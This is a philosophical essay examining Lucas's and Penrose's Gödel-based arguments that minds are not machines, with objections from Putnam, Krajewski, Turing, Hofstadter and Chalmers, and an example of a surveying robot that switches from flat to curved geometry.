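People may be in the same position. In *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), an issue of Studia Semiotyczne on arguments like Lucas's, the philosopher Stanisław Krajewski lists as a corollary of Gödel's theorems that people cannot fully describe their notion of a natural number. One can try to exclude the additional elements by saying that every number is finitely many steps from 0, but "finitely many" needs an interpretation too. If people nevertheless mean the ordinary numbers, something other than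 their axioms must determine this, perhaps the way they count things. A defender of the argument would have to explain why a computer that counts sheep passing through a gate could not mean the ordinary numbers for the same reason.

Lucas himself relies on the difference between rules and meaning. He objects to a machine that adopts the negation of its own Gödel sentence as an axiom, because the resulting system does not admit "the natural interpretation". He compares it to non-Desarguian plane geometries. Desargues's theorem says that if the lines joining the corresponding corners of two triangles meet at one point, then the three points where their corresponding sides meet lie on one line. The basic axioms of plane geometry do not imply this, so it fails in some consistent geometries. Lucas describes these as "not actually inconsistent, but rather wrong", but they are wrong only as descriptions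 of the ordinary plane. Likewise, the machine's new axiom is false of the ordinary numbers but true in some other models, so we can't call the machine mistaken until we decide what its symbols mean.

One might conclude that a program's symbols have no meaning until a person gives them one. That conclusion would count against computationalism, but it would also contradict premise 2, because an algorithm would then not be an interpretation.

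A separate claim is that what a physical system computes depends on an observer. Suppose an electronic component gives a high voltage if both its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. It computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if a high voltage stands for "false". *Review of Self-Modifying Systems* attributes a more general view to the systems theorist George Kampis, that every model depends on an external interpreting system that is "not accessible from within the model itself". The claim about observers does not depend on incompleteness, since it applies even to a component too simple to do arithmetic. It does not support premise 2 either, because a device with several equally good interpretations does not have a fixed one. Anyone who accepts the claim could reject computationalism directly, by arguing that whether someone is conscious does not depend on how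 other people label voltages.

### A program that changes its geometry

A program's theory of the world can also change while its instructions stay the same. Imagine a surveying robot on a perfectly spherical planet with a radius of 1,000 km. It runs the following program:

1. Start with flat geometry, in which the angles of every triangle add up to 180°.
2. Measure the area and the angles of a new triangle, and compare the sum of the angles with the prediction.
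3. If the error is more than 0.5°, switch to curved geometry, in which the sum is 180° plus k times the area. Choose k to fit the latest triangle.
4. Go back to step 2.

On a sphere, the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180°, and the excess is proportional to the area. On this planet it is 5.73° for every 100,000 km². The robot therefore obtains these results:

| Triangle | Area (km²) | Geometry in use | Predicted sum | Measured sum | Error |
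|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | flat | 180.00° | 180.01° | 0.01° |
| 2 | 1,000 | flat | 180.00° | 180.06° | 0.06° |
| 3 | 10,000 | flat | 180.00° | 180.57° | 0.57° |
| 4 | 100,000 | curved | 185.70° | 185.73° | 0.03° |

The third triangle makes the robot switch and set k to 0.57° per 10,000 km². Its next prediction is almost exactly right, whereas flat geometry would have been wrong by 5.73°. The robot could also calculate from k that the planet's radius is about 1,003 km.

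The two geometries contradict each other. In flat geometry, exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point not on the line. On a sphere, the counterparts of straight lines are great circles such as the equator, and any two of them meet, so there are no parallels. Yet the robot followed the same four instructions throughout. Anyone who identified its program with Euclidean geometry would have wrongly concluded that it could never predict that a triangle's angles add up to more than 180°.

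A defender can object that the programmer supplied both geometries and the rule for switching, so the robot never left its real interpretation, which includes all three. But the programmer could have supplied less. A different program might try every formula that combines the area with numbers and arithmetical operations, starting with the shortest, and adopt the first that fits all the triangles so far. It might find a formula its programmer had never thought of, but it would still describe the world only in terms of areas and angles. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman attribute this kind of predefined ontology to all algorithms, and the description is fair for this robot.

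However, the objection changes what "interpretation" means. If an interpretation is the theory that someone uses at a particular time, premise 3 is plausible, because people do abandon theories. For example, physicists abandoned Euclidean geometry as an exact description of space when they accepted general relativity. But premise 2 is then false, because the robot abandons Euclidean geometry too.

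Suppose instead that an interpretation is the whole process that produces someone's theories. Then premise 2 is true, because nothing an algorithm does can take it outside the algorithm. But premise 3 would mean that people can leave the process that produces their own thoughts, and changing their theories is no evidence that they can. When physicists accepted relativity, their brains presumably kept working by the same laws as before. The argument sounds convincing if one reads "interpretation" as the whole process in premise 2 and as a theory in premise 3, but then the conclusion does not follow.

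People can also think about the process itself, for example by studying neuroscience, but they don't leave the process by thinking about it, just as a biologist who studies digestion goes on digesting. Programs can also inspect and alter their own code. Defending premise 3 in the demanding sense requires finding something that human minds do and no algorithm could do. Lucas tries to do this with his main argument about Gödel sentences.

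Lucas does discuss machines that change their axioms. The American logician Hartley Rogers had suggested programming a machine to add unproved statements to its axioms, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and to drop them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas answers that if the machine follows definite rules in doing this, "we can set about doing a Goedel on this system", and if it proceeds at random, it will not be a convincing imitation of intelligence. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospective on his original paper, repeats the point, arguing that a machine that revised its axioms would need precise instructions for detecting contradictions and for the order in which to revise.

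The instructions for revising would be fixed, but the axioms that survive need not be the theorems of any formal system. Consider statements of the form "every number has property P", such as Goldbach's conjecture, where a machine can check P for any given number. Suppose a program accepts these statements one by one, tests each on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and permanently drops any that fail. It will eventually drop every false statement and never drop a true one, so the survivors are exactly the true statements. They include the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal system to which Gödel's theorem applies, because such a sentence is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a certain proof. No machine can print a list of all the survivors without also printing falsehoods, so Lucas cannot apply Gödel's procedure to them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark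 Gold independently analysed trial-and-error procedures of this kind in 1965.

Lucas could reply that this program does not produce the surviving statements "as being true", because it can never determine which statements on its current list will survive. This is a serious limitation, and the list may contain falsehoods at every stage. But mathematicians who adopt an axiom without proof also risk having to withdraw it.

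### The dispute over levels

Hofstadter and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Robert Kirk object that Lucas confuses two levels of a machine. As Lucas reports the objection, the machine performs its basic operations at a fundamental level and is supposed to resemble a mind at the level of input and output. Fixed rules at the fundamental level do not make the thinking at the input and output level a formal system. Dennett adds that people joke, nod, make slips of the tongue and contradict themselves (sometimes deliberately) rather than sit around uttering theorems.

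In *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind*, Nenu (2022) explains how Hofstadter applies the idea of levels to the brain. At the lower level, neurons follow rules. Groups of neurons that fire together make up what Hofstadter calls symbols, each of which corresponds to a concept, and a thought is a trip through several symbols. Some symbols represent other symbols, and a particularly complex one represents the self, so the symbols form a tangle with no clear top or bottom. Nenu compares this with M. C. Escher's *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands appear to draw each other. Neither hand comes first in the picture, but Escher drew both, and he is not part of the loop. Hofstadter calls a level like Escher's inviolate, and in the brain it is the level of the neurons.

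Hofstadter considers jumping out of the system an inherent property of intelligence, but he also believes there is a level nobody jumps out of. These views are compatible if people can leave a way of thinking but not the activity of their neurons.

Nenu criticises Hofstadter for leaving out too many details. For example, Hofstadter gives no instructions for constructing a self-symbol out of neurons, whereas Gödel gave instructions for constructing his sentence. But the objection to Lucas does not depend on these details. In Hofstadter's account, symbols overlap and can be active to different degrees. Nenu uses these features to argue against a psychological version of the incompleteness theorems, since the theorems require exact formulas and rules of inference.

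Lucas replies that a compiler, which translates a programming language into the machine's basic instructions, is deterministic. Every sequence of operations at one level has a definite counterpart at the other, so the higher level is just as rule-bound as the lower one. He also answers Dennett by arguing that many people can assert basic truths of arithmetic and follow elementary logical inferences when asked, so a machine that represents a human mind must be able to do this too, whatever else it does. For example, a machine that could not pass O-level maths, an English school examination, would be a poor representation of a graduate.

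Lucas is right that determinism carries over from one level to the other. If a deterministic program answers questions about arithmetic, a machine can list all the answers it would ever give, however informal its thinking seems. But Gödel's theorem also requires consistency, which does not carry over. Suppose a program simulates a child who believes that 7 × 8 = 54. The processor does every multiplication correctly while running the simulation, but the simulated child still gives the wrong answer. A formal system that described the processor could be sound, with theorems such as "after step 5,000, the screen shows 54". The child's assertions are a different set of sentences, and some of them are false. A compiler only translates instructions into other instructions, so its reliability has no bearing on whether the program's assertions are true or even consistent.

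So Lucas must also assume that any machine that plausibly represented a mind would be consistent in its assertions about arithmetic. Hofstadter sees no particular reason why strict propositional logic should emerge from an intelligent program. Lucas answers that unless something close to it did, the program would not plausibly represent a mind. They disagree about how consistent human thinking is, and the fact that machines follow fixed rules does not settle that question.

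### The regress of rules

*AI is not enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends premise 2 without using Gödel's theorems. It argues that if an algorithm can solve a problem, something has to find that algorithm. If another algorithm finds it, something must have found that one too, and so on without end. The post concludes that something non-algorithmic must be involved at some point, and that an AI can never go beyond the axioms it already has because "the rules can't be determined by rules". Its main example is the axioms for the natural numbers. People find them obvious, but according to the post no algorithm could derive them from anything weaker.

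A commenter replies that deriving axioms inside a formal system is different from inventing them. The axioms of arithmetic do not follow from anything weaker, so people cannot derive them that way either. The mathematician Giuseppe Peano must have arrived at his axioms by some other process, and the post gives no reason to think that an algorithm could not carry it out.

The same commenter compares new axioms to large numbers. A processor that works with 32-bit numbers can handle whole numbers only up to 4,294,967,295 in a single operation, but a program can store a larger number in several pieces and add them piece by piece, carrying from each piece to the next. The commenter argues that a program can likewise produce new axioms and rules by following fixed ones.

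The comparison shows that many basic operations together can overcome a limit that applies to each one, but it does not show that the new axioms would be useful. A program can produce every possible axiom by listing all finite strings of symbols, and the poster objects that this solves nothing unless something selects the useful ones.

For some problems, a program can select the algorithm too. Another commenter describes a program that runs all possible programs in turns, so that one that never stops cannot hold up the others, and checks whether each output solves the problem. If the problem is to find two factors of a large number, for example, the program checks an answer by multiplying them. A single fixed program can therefore find a solution without anyone choosing the algorithm that produces it, although the search might take impossibly long. No comparable check exists for the truth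 of a new axiom, but people do not have an infallible one either.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm". One commenter distinguishes a technique that provably accomplishes a particular task from any describable process that sometimes finishes, with no guarantee of success. Long division is an algorithm in both senses, but a rule of thumb for inventing theories is one only in the looser sense. The post shows at most that nobody has an algorithm guaranteed to design better intelligence. Computationalism needs only the looser sense, as long as a Turing machine could carry out the process. Another commenter complains that many participants use "algorithm" so broadly that it covers any deterministic process. The complaint has some force, but the Turing machine condition keeps computationalism from being empty, because a physical process that no Turing machine could reproduce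 would refute it.

The regress also applies to minds that are not algorithms. If people solve problems by some non-algorithmic method, then by the same reasoning something must have found that method, and something else must have found whatever found it. The poster answers that the chain could end in something fundamentally indeterminate, which quantum mechanics may hint at. But if the chain can end in something that nothing earlier determined, it could also end in an algorithm. Lucas thinks random choices would not make a machine intelligent, and it is no clearer how they would help a person find good axioms.

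For actual computers, the chain leads back through programmers to human culture, biological evolution and finally the laws of nature. The poster eventually concedes that the argument fails if the laws of nature are an algorithm that was there from the beginning, but rejects this possibility because it would make the laws arbitrary, and believes a deeper order lies behind them. Even if that order exists, it concerns only where the first rules came from. A commenter points out that if the finger of God had put intelligence into a computer, everything that happened afterwards could still be algorithmic.

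A different regress concerns how anyone applies a rule. It comes from a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895, in which a Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Suppose the premises are "every number that ends in 0 is divisible by 5" and "70 ends in 0". Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept another premise, that if these two are true, then 70 is divisible by 5. The Tortoise accepts it and still refuses, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on for ever. Adding premises does not help, because at some point one has to draw the conclusion.

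Lucas cites the dialogue to show that people must be ready to recognise some inferences as valid "without more ado". But computers also avoid the regress, because a processor carries out an instruction without first looking up another instruction that tells it to do so. Lucas also claims that rational people extend the range of inferences they accept beyond any limits laid down in advance. He allows that they can formalise each new inference afterwards, and denies only that any formalisation will include every valid argument. The Tortoise's regress does not establish this second claim, because it arises even for someone who never accepts a new kind of inference.

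## Whether a mind can see truths that a machine cannot prove

The argument's third premise is that a conscious mind can step outside any interpretation it uses. People change their theories, but so do programs, so this alone does not distinguish them. In 1961, Lucas tried to distinguish them by finding a statement that a given machine can never produce as true but that a person can see is true. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, finds the same idea in the American logician Emil Post, who wrote in 1941 that once someone has made a logic machine, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove".

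### Lucas's argument

Lucas argues in six steps:

1. A mechanist, meaning someone who believes that minds are machines, specifies a machine M and claims that it is a complete model of a person's mind.
2. M corresponds to a formal system F, whose theorems are the statements that M can produce as true.
3. M must be able to do simple arithmetic, because people can. Gödel's procedure therefore applies to F and gives a Gödel sentence G.
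4. If F is consistent, it does not prove G, so M cannot produce G as true.
5. The person follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true.
6. The person can do something that M cannot, so M is not a complete model of the person's mind.

Lucas's argument works against a mechanist who claims that a certain mathematician's knowledge of arithmetic consists of the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA). The mathematician believes that PA's axioms are true and that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. She infers that PA is consistent and that its Gödel sentence is true. PA cannot prove that sentence, so the mechanist was wrong about her.

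The mechanist may then propose a better machine, such as one with G as an extra axiom, but that machine will have its own Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first and wins only by specifying a machine that Lucas cannot fault. He sees no contradiction in saying that each piece of mind-like behaviour can be simulated by some machine but that no single machine can simulate every piece. Similarly, every number has a greater one, but no number is greater than all the others.

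In the retrospective he presented in 1990, Lucas calls the argument a schema for constructing refutations and denies that it is a "knock-down proof" that minds are inherently better than machines. The first part is a strict refutation of a particular machine, by means that the mechanist must accept. Only the second part, which he calls "hand-waving", extends the argument to all machines, on the grounds that someone who has learned to construct such refutations can adapt them to each new machine.

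### Putnam's objection

Lucas (2003) recalls in *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk from 1996, that Hilary Putnam raised the most serious objection when Lucas first put the argument to him. The objection to step 5 is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only the conditional Con(F) → G, "if F is consistent, then G". Any F covered by the second incompleteness theorem also proves this conditional, so proving it does not distinguish the person from the machine.

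| Statement | Can F prove it? | Can the person know it? |
|---|---|---|
| If F is consistent, then G | yes | yes |
| F is consistent | not if F is consistent | only with other grounds for trusting F |
| G | not if F is consistent | only with other grounds for trusting F |

According to Putnam, Lucas starts from "I can see that if F is consistent, then G is true" and wrongly infers "if F is consistent, then I can see that G is true". A lottery player would make the same mistake by reasoning from "I know that if my ticket has the winning number, I have won" to "if my ticket has the winning number, I know that I have won". The ticket may have the winning number even if its owner has not heard the result. Likewise, F may be consistent and G true even if the person cannot tell.

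The mathematician in the PA example had grounds for believing PA's axioms as well as Gödel's reasoning. Step 5 works for another machine only if the person has comparable grounds for trusting that machine.

### Frege's system

The German logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from pure logic and published the first volume of his system in 1893. One of its axioms, Basic Law V, implies that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. The property of being prime, for example, gives the set of prime numbers. In June 1902, when the second volume was already at the printer's, Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the property of being a set that is not a member of itself. The set of primes has this property, because it is not a prime number. Frege's axiom implies that there is a set R of all the sets with this property. R is then a member of itself exactly when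 it is not a member of itself, which is a contradiction.

Russell's contradiction is a version of Cantor's diagonal argument. It can be pictured as a table with a row and a column for each set, and a "yes" wherever the column's set is a member of the row's set. The row for R, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, would have the opposite of each entry on the diagonal. It would therefore differ from every row in the table, but Frege's axiom implies that it is one of them. Frege proposed a weaker axiom in an appendix, but later logicians showed that it failed too.

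If a mechanist had proposed Frege's system as a model of mathematical reasoning in 1901, an opponent who already knew Gödel's technique might have found the axioms evident, as the mathematician did those of PA, and declared the system's Gödel sentence true. But the sentence is false, because Frege's system is inconsistent and therefore proves every sentence, including that one. Krajewski points out that one such error is enough to make a person's arithmetic contradictory. The proof of the Gödel sentence has a code number, and one can verify in basic arithmetic that this number codes such a proof, but the sentence implies that no number does.

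Lucas accepts that naive set theory, the intuitive view of sets on which Frege relied, was deeply embedded in common sense and proved inconsistent. He also accepts that simple arithmetic could conceivably prove inconsistent too. People would then reject the faulty axioms and construct a new system, which they would again believe to be consistent without being able to prove it. Mathematicians did much the same after Russell's discovery. But this concession makes the knowledge in step 5 a well-supported belief that might turn out to be false.

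A system can also be consistent without anyone knowing that it is. The American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a set theory called NF in 1937, and in 2020 Krajewski still cited it as a system whose consistency was unknown. The mathematician Randall Holmes had been working on a consistency proof, which Sky Wilshaw verified in 2024 with Lean, a computer program that checks proofs. For decades, logicians who understood Gödel's theorem could construct NF's Gödel sentence but could not tell whether it was true.

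Lucas replies to Putnam that people can sometimes prove a system consistent from outside it. His example is the logician Gerhard Gentzen's consistency proof for PA. Gentzen assigned each proof in PA an ordinal, one of the numbers that extend the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on beyond the finite numbers. He showed that any proof of a contradiction could be turned into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this step would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible, so PA has no proof of a contradiction. PA cannot prove that descending sequences must end for all the ordinals Gentzen used, so his proof does not conflict with the second incompleteness theorem.

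Lucas concedes that one can also question the consistency of the wider principles. A machine that has these principles as axioms can carry out Gentzen's proof as well as a person can. The proof shows that something outside PA can establish PA's consistency, but not that only a mind can do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that although people may be able to step outside PA in this way, it is unclear how they could step outside themselves to show their own consistency.

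### Asking the mechanist

Lucas's main answer to Putnam is that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency. In the 1996 talk, Lucas compares this to Oxford's two public examinations. A machine that the mechanist cannot certify as consistent fails the first, because it is not a plausible model of a mind. A machine that is certified fails the second, because the person now knows that its Gödel sentence is true and the machine cannot prove it. Alternatively, Lucas asks the mechanist whether the machine can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent. If it cannot, it is consistent, because an inconsistent machine could prove every sentence, and so its Gödel sentence is true.

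These inferences are valid, but the person makes them using information that the machine lacks. M already has the conditional "if F is consistent, then G". If someone tells M that F is consistent, and M accepts this as readily as the person does, M can infer G in one step. Lucas could object that M would then be a different machine, but by that standard the person has also become a different person. A fair comparison would give the mechanist's answer to both or neither, and then G would not distinguish them. Krajewski likewise observes that a machine could carry out Lucas's whole procedure of asking the question and responding to the answer.

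The mechanist may also not know the answer. Lucas says that such a mechanist should go and find out. But computationalism can be true even if nobody can specify the right algorithm. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued on similar grounds that people might be machines without being able to discover which machines they are.

Krajewski proves that no algorithm can list all the consistent machines. If one could, a machine K could go through the list and print the Gödel sentence of each. All these sentences would be true, so K would be consistent and on the list itself. K would then print its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent machine can do. So a mechanist who could certify every consistent machine, and no others, could do something no algorithm can. Lucas cannot demand this ability without assuming his conclusion. He replies in the retrospective that he needs certificates only for the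 machines that mechanists seriously propose. That is reasonable for PA, but a serious model of a whole mathematician would be far more complicated and correspondingly harder to certify.

Krajewski also proves a theorem about anyone who tries to refute machines systematically. If a person follows a computable rule that answers every consistent machine with a sentence the machine does not produce, then the person's replies, taken together, are inconsistent. This holds whether or not the sentences are Gödel sentences, or even true. Because the rule is computable, some machine K prints every reply the rule gives. If the replies were consistent, K would be a consistent machine, and the rule would answer it with a sentence K does not print. That is impossible, because K prints every reply.

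An algorithm that responds to every consistent machine with that machine's Gödel sentence must also respond to some inconsistent machines, because no algorithm can respond to all the consistent ones and no others. The Gödel sentences of inconsistent machines are false, so some of the algorithm's replies are false.

Lucas can avoid Krajewski's theorem by denying that he follows a computable rule. In the retrospective, he says that the general style of arguing is not precisely specified and so cannot be programmed into a machine, although an intelligent mind can apply it. But this reply assumes that people have an ability no algorithm could match, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

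### Whether people are consistent

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Such a machine corresponds to an inconsistent system, which proves every sentence. If the system proves p, it also proves "p or q" for any q, and if it proves "not p" as well, q follows. So there is no sentence that a person can produce and the machine cannot.

Lucas replies that people's contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", like the occasional malfunction of a machine. People withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. If they were inconsistent machines, he says, they would be content to affirm both halves and be willing to say anything.

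An inconsistent mind need not believe every statement, because a system's rules may allow a conclusion that nobody using the system ever draws. Frege's system was inconsistent and therefore proves that 2 + 2 = 5, but Frege did not believe it. He had not found the contradiction, and when Russell showed it to him, he tried to repair the system. A machine could also use inconsistent rules for a very long time without reaching a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another possibility, that people reason in a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement.

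Lucas considers a machine that avoids contradictions with a stop-rule. Whenever it has proved both p and "not p", it keeps the statement with the shorter proof and rejects the other. He objects that the machine would accept a form of inference in one case and refuse it in another merely because the conclusion was inconvenient. This is a good criticism of that stop-rule, but a machine could instead permanently discard the axiom that caused the contradiction, as Lucas says people do. He claims that a fallible but self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results. However, the program that provisionally accepts general statements about numbers and drops those that fail a test is a counterexample, because the statements that survive are not the theorems of any formal system.

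Mistakes can also go unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found a gap in it eleven years later, in 1890, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Until then, mathematicians could not tell this mistake from their real knowledge by how convincing it seemed, even if Lucas could call it a malfunction.

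Lucas admits in the retrospective that the argument "can avail us nothing" against the idea that people have an inconsistency so deep that it would take a very long time to appear. He argues that this idea leads to nihilism. Mechanists claim to hold their position for rational reasons, but he says there could be no rational case for mechanism if all minds were ultimately inconsistent.

Frege's system suggests that this is too pessimistic. Logicians later showed that his derivation of arithmetic still works if Basic Law V is replaced with the weaker principle that two properties apply to equally many things if and only if the things with one property can be paired one to one with the things with the other. This principle is consistent if a standard strong form of arithmetic is. So most of Frege's reasoning was valuable even though his system was inconsistent.

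Lucas's remaining defence is that people must assume they are consistent if they are to think at all. But they could need that assumption and still be inconsistent.

### Human limitations

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas that people have limitations like those of machines. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he is saying that he cannot consistently assert it. It seems, then, that he cannot consistently assert it, in which case it is true. Other people can say that it is true without difficulty.

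Lucas has trouble with the sentence because it is about him, not because other people have a special kind of mind that he lacks. M cannot prove G for a similar reason, but another machine with stronger axioms can.

Whiteley's sentence is an imperfect parallel to G, because "consistently assert" is vague, whereas G is an exact statement of arithmetic. Lucas could also silently believe Whiteley's sentence without asserting it. Changing "assert" to "believe" would fix this second problem but leave the vagueness. Hofstadter took up Whiteley's objection in 1981, and J. Martin and K. Engleman defended Lucas against him in 1990. In his 1996 talk, Lucas answers critics who point out human limitations by accepting that minds have them and claiming only that a mind differs in some respect from each particular machine.

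But Whiteley's example also casts doubt on this weaker claim. If Lucas's mind were M, others could establish that G is true, but he could not. To rule this out, he would have to show that he can establish G, so he would again need to know that F is consistent.

The American philosopher David Lewis objected in 1969 that Lucas would have to produce much more than individual Gödel sentences. Lewis used "Lucas arithmetic" to mean ordinary arithmetic plus the further truths that Lucas's method justifies. He accepted that a being who could produce all of Lucas arithmetic would not be a Turing machine, but he saw no reason to believe that Lucas could do this, or could in general verify whether a given statement belonged to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Lucas's reply that he needs to produce "only a small, relevant part".

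Lucas is right that one sentence is enough to distinguish him from one machine. But every sentence can be proved by some machine, since a machine can have that sentence as an axiom. Lucas therefore has to find, for whichever machine the mechanist proposes, a sentence that the machine cannot prove and that he knows is true. Lewis doubted that Lucas could always do this, and Putnam's objection explains why it is difficult.

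Another objection is that human lives are finite. The philosopher David Boyer pointed out in 1983 that once Lucas or the dancer Fred Astaire is dead, a machine can reproduce everything he did. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years says about 467 million words, which would fit easily on a memory card. Lucas agrees that a computer could show a complete film of his life after his death, and remarks that "when I am dead it will be easy to outwit me". But he says his argument is about whether a machine can copy him while he is alive and still able to do many different things.

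This is a good answer to Boyer, because a recording contains no replies to questions that nobody asked. But it makes the argument depend on what people could do under idealised conditions, and a single lifetime might be too short even to read the specification of a machine as complicated as a brain. Lucas replies that other mathematicians could help him, and in the 1996 talk he adds computers. With enough help, people could perhaps write down the Gödel sentence of any machine, since the procedure is mechanical. They would still need to know whether the machine was consistent, and unlimited time would not guarantee an answer, because no algorithm can settle the question for every machine. Lucas would have to assume that idealised people can do better than any algorithm.

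The philosopher David Coder raised a related objection in 1969. Many people cannot understand Gödel's theorem, he said, so the argument covers only a few competent logicians. Lucas replied that the others are not machines either, and that this is just more obvious for those who understand the theorem. His reply is plausible if the argument works for anyone, since learning logic is unlikely to change whether a person is a machine.

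### Turing on fallible machines

Turing (1950) considered an argument of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, eleven years before Lucas published his, and called it the mathematical objection. He accepts that every machine fails on some questions and that the superiority people feel when it does is genuine, but he attaches little importance to that feeling. He argues that people often give wrong answers too, and that each success is a "petty triumph" over a single machine, with "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines."

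Lucas answers that he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior. A mechanist needs a single machine that can do everything a mind can, so even one trivial difference refutes mechanism. This is a fair answer to the remark about petty triumphs, but Turing's point about fallibility is harder to answer.

Turing said in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (cited in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). His theorem about the halting problem shows that a machine that never gives a wrong answer about whether programs eventually stop must leave some cases unanswered, whereas a machine allowed to make mistakes can give an answer for every program. For example, if a program has run for a billion steps and keeps filling its memory in the same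 pattern, the machine may reasonably answer that it will never stop.

A fallible machine could judge its own consistency in the same way. Suppose F describes what the machine proves, and the machine keeps its proofs separate from its less certain judgements. If it has checked millions of its theorems and never found a contradiction, it might judge that F is consistent and therefore that G is true. Neither this judgement nor Lucas's case for human consistency is a proof. Lucas says in the retrospective that knowledge requires adequate backing, not infallibility, and he applies this to people's knowledge of their own consistency. If that standard is good enough for people, he needs a reason why a machine could not meet it.

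Lucas could build a new system from everything the machine ever asserts, including its judgements, and use that system's Gödel sentence. But he would have to know that all these fallible judgements are consistent with one another and with the machine's proofs. He would rarely have good reason to believe this about a machine that resembled a person, or about himself.

Putnam made a similar point in 1995, in a passage that Krajewski quotes. Mathematicians sometimes change their minds about what they have proved, so a program that simulates them would also have to revise its conclusions. Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

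### What survives of the premise

In *Satan stultified*, a reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) accepts that the argument is not purely mathematical and needs philosophical premises. It most needs the premise that people can recognise the consistency of any machine that could plausibly model them. Neither Gödel's theorem nor Lucas's replies establish this premise.

A weaker version of premise 3 survives. People can know arithmetical truths that a formal system cannot prove if they understand the system and have good grounds for believing that it is sound, as the mathematician did with PA. The argument does not show that she can do the same with a system that describes all her own reasoning, because she may be unable to recognise that system as consistent, or even to identify it. Krajewski concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only the case in which the mind is equivalent to a consistent machine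 and can also prove the formula that expresses the machine's consistency.

To illustrate what remains possible, Krajewski imagines robots that evolve on the Moon for many generations, until one of them, Luke, has exactly the same mathematical abilities as Lucas. Luke's program is too intricate for anyone to analyse. Lucas might say that if Luke is consistent, Luke's Gödel sentence is true, but he could not establish that Luke is consistent. Luke could say the same about Lucas.

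In 1941, twenty years before Lucas published his paper, Post wrote that it was invalid to conclude that man is not a machine, and that one could say only that "man cannot construct a machine which can do all the thinking he can". Even this weaker claim goes too far, because people might construct such a machine by trial and error without being able to prove that they had succeeded.

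## Penrose's second argument and Gödel's disjunction

Lucas's argument fails if the person cannot tell whether the machine is consistent. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose first answers that mathematicians could check any system that described their own reasoning. They would find its axioms true and its rules valid, because these would be the axioms and rules they already rely on. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), a review of the book, Chalmers objects that the system might simulate a whole brain, receiving a statement and eventually outputting "yes" or "no". Craig's method could turn this simulation into axioms and rules, but they might be about as complicated as the simulation, and nobody could see that they were valid.

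The book contains a second argument, which does not require anyone to examine the system. Penrose presents it in a dialogue with an imaginary robot mathematician, and Chalmers thinks most commentators missed it.

### The supposition "I am F"

In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) restates the argument in the first person. "I am F" is short for the claim that the formal system F contains every method of mathematical proof that is accessible to humans in principle. A mathematician could then reason as follows:

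1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof lead only to truths, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. If I am F, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If I am F, then F can establish this as well.
6. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can infer G(F′). This contradicts step 4.
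7. So I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to every other system that Gödel's theorem covers.

The mathematician would not need to read F, even if it were a billion-line program that nobody understands. She infers from the supposition and her trust in her own methods that F is sound.

The argument needs F′ as well as F, because the contradiction arises only from F′ seeming able to prove its own Gödel sentence. If the mathematician considered only F's Gödel sentence, she would find that F′ can prove it, which is not a contradiction because a stronger system can often prove the Gödel sentence of a weaker one.

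Chalmers starts his version from "I know that I am F" and therefore concludes only that nobody could know that they are F. Penrose replies that he needs only the supposition "I am F", so his conclusion is that nobody is F, whatever anyone knows or believes.

### Chalmers's diagnosis

Chalmers finds none of the usual flaws in this argument, but he traces the contradiction to step 2, where the mathematician takes it as certain that her own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's commentators, he adapts a result by the logician Martin Löb to show that such certainty leads to a contradiction even without assuming she is a machine.

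Consider a reasoner who knows Peano arithmetic, and let her "beliefs" be the statements that she can assert with complete certainty. Chalmers makes four assumptions about her:

- If she can assert a statement, she can also assert that she believes it.
- She can assert that if she believes A and believes "if A, then C", she also believes C.
- She can assert that if she believes something, she believes that she believes it.
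- She can assert that she never believes a contradiction.

Gödel's diagonal construction provides a sentence N that she can prove equivalent to "I do not believe N". She can then reason: "If I believed N, I would believe that I believed it. But N implies that I do not believe it, so I would also believe that I did not believe it. I would then believe a contradiction, which I never do. So I do not believe N."

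This conclusion is equivalent to N, so she can assert N. By the first assumption, she can also assert that she believes N. But she has just asserted that she does not, so she has contradicted herself.

None of the four assumptions implies that she follows an algorithm. No consistent reasoner who knows arithmetic, human or machine, can satisfy all four. Chalmers rejects the fourth, and concludes that people may be sound but cannot know with complete certainty that they are.

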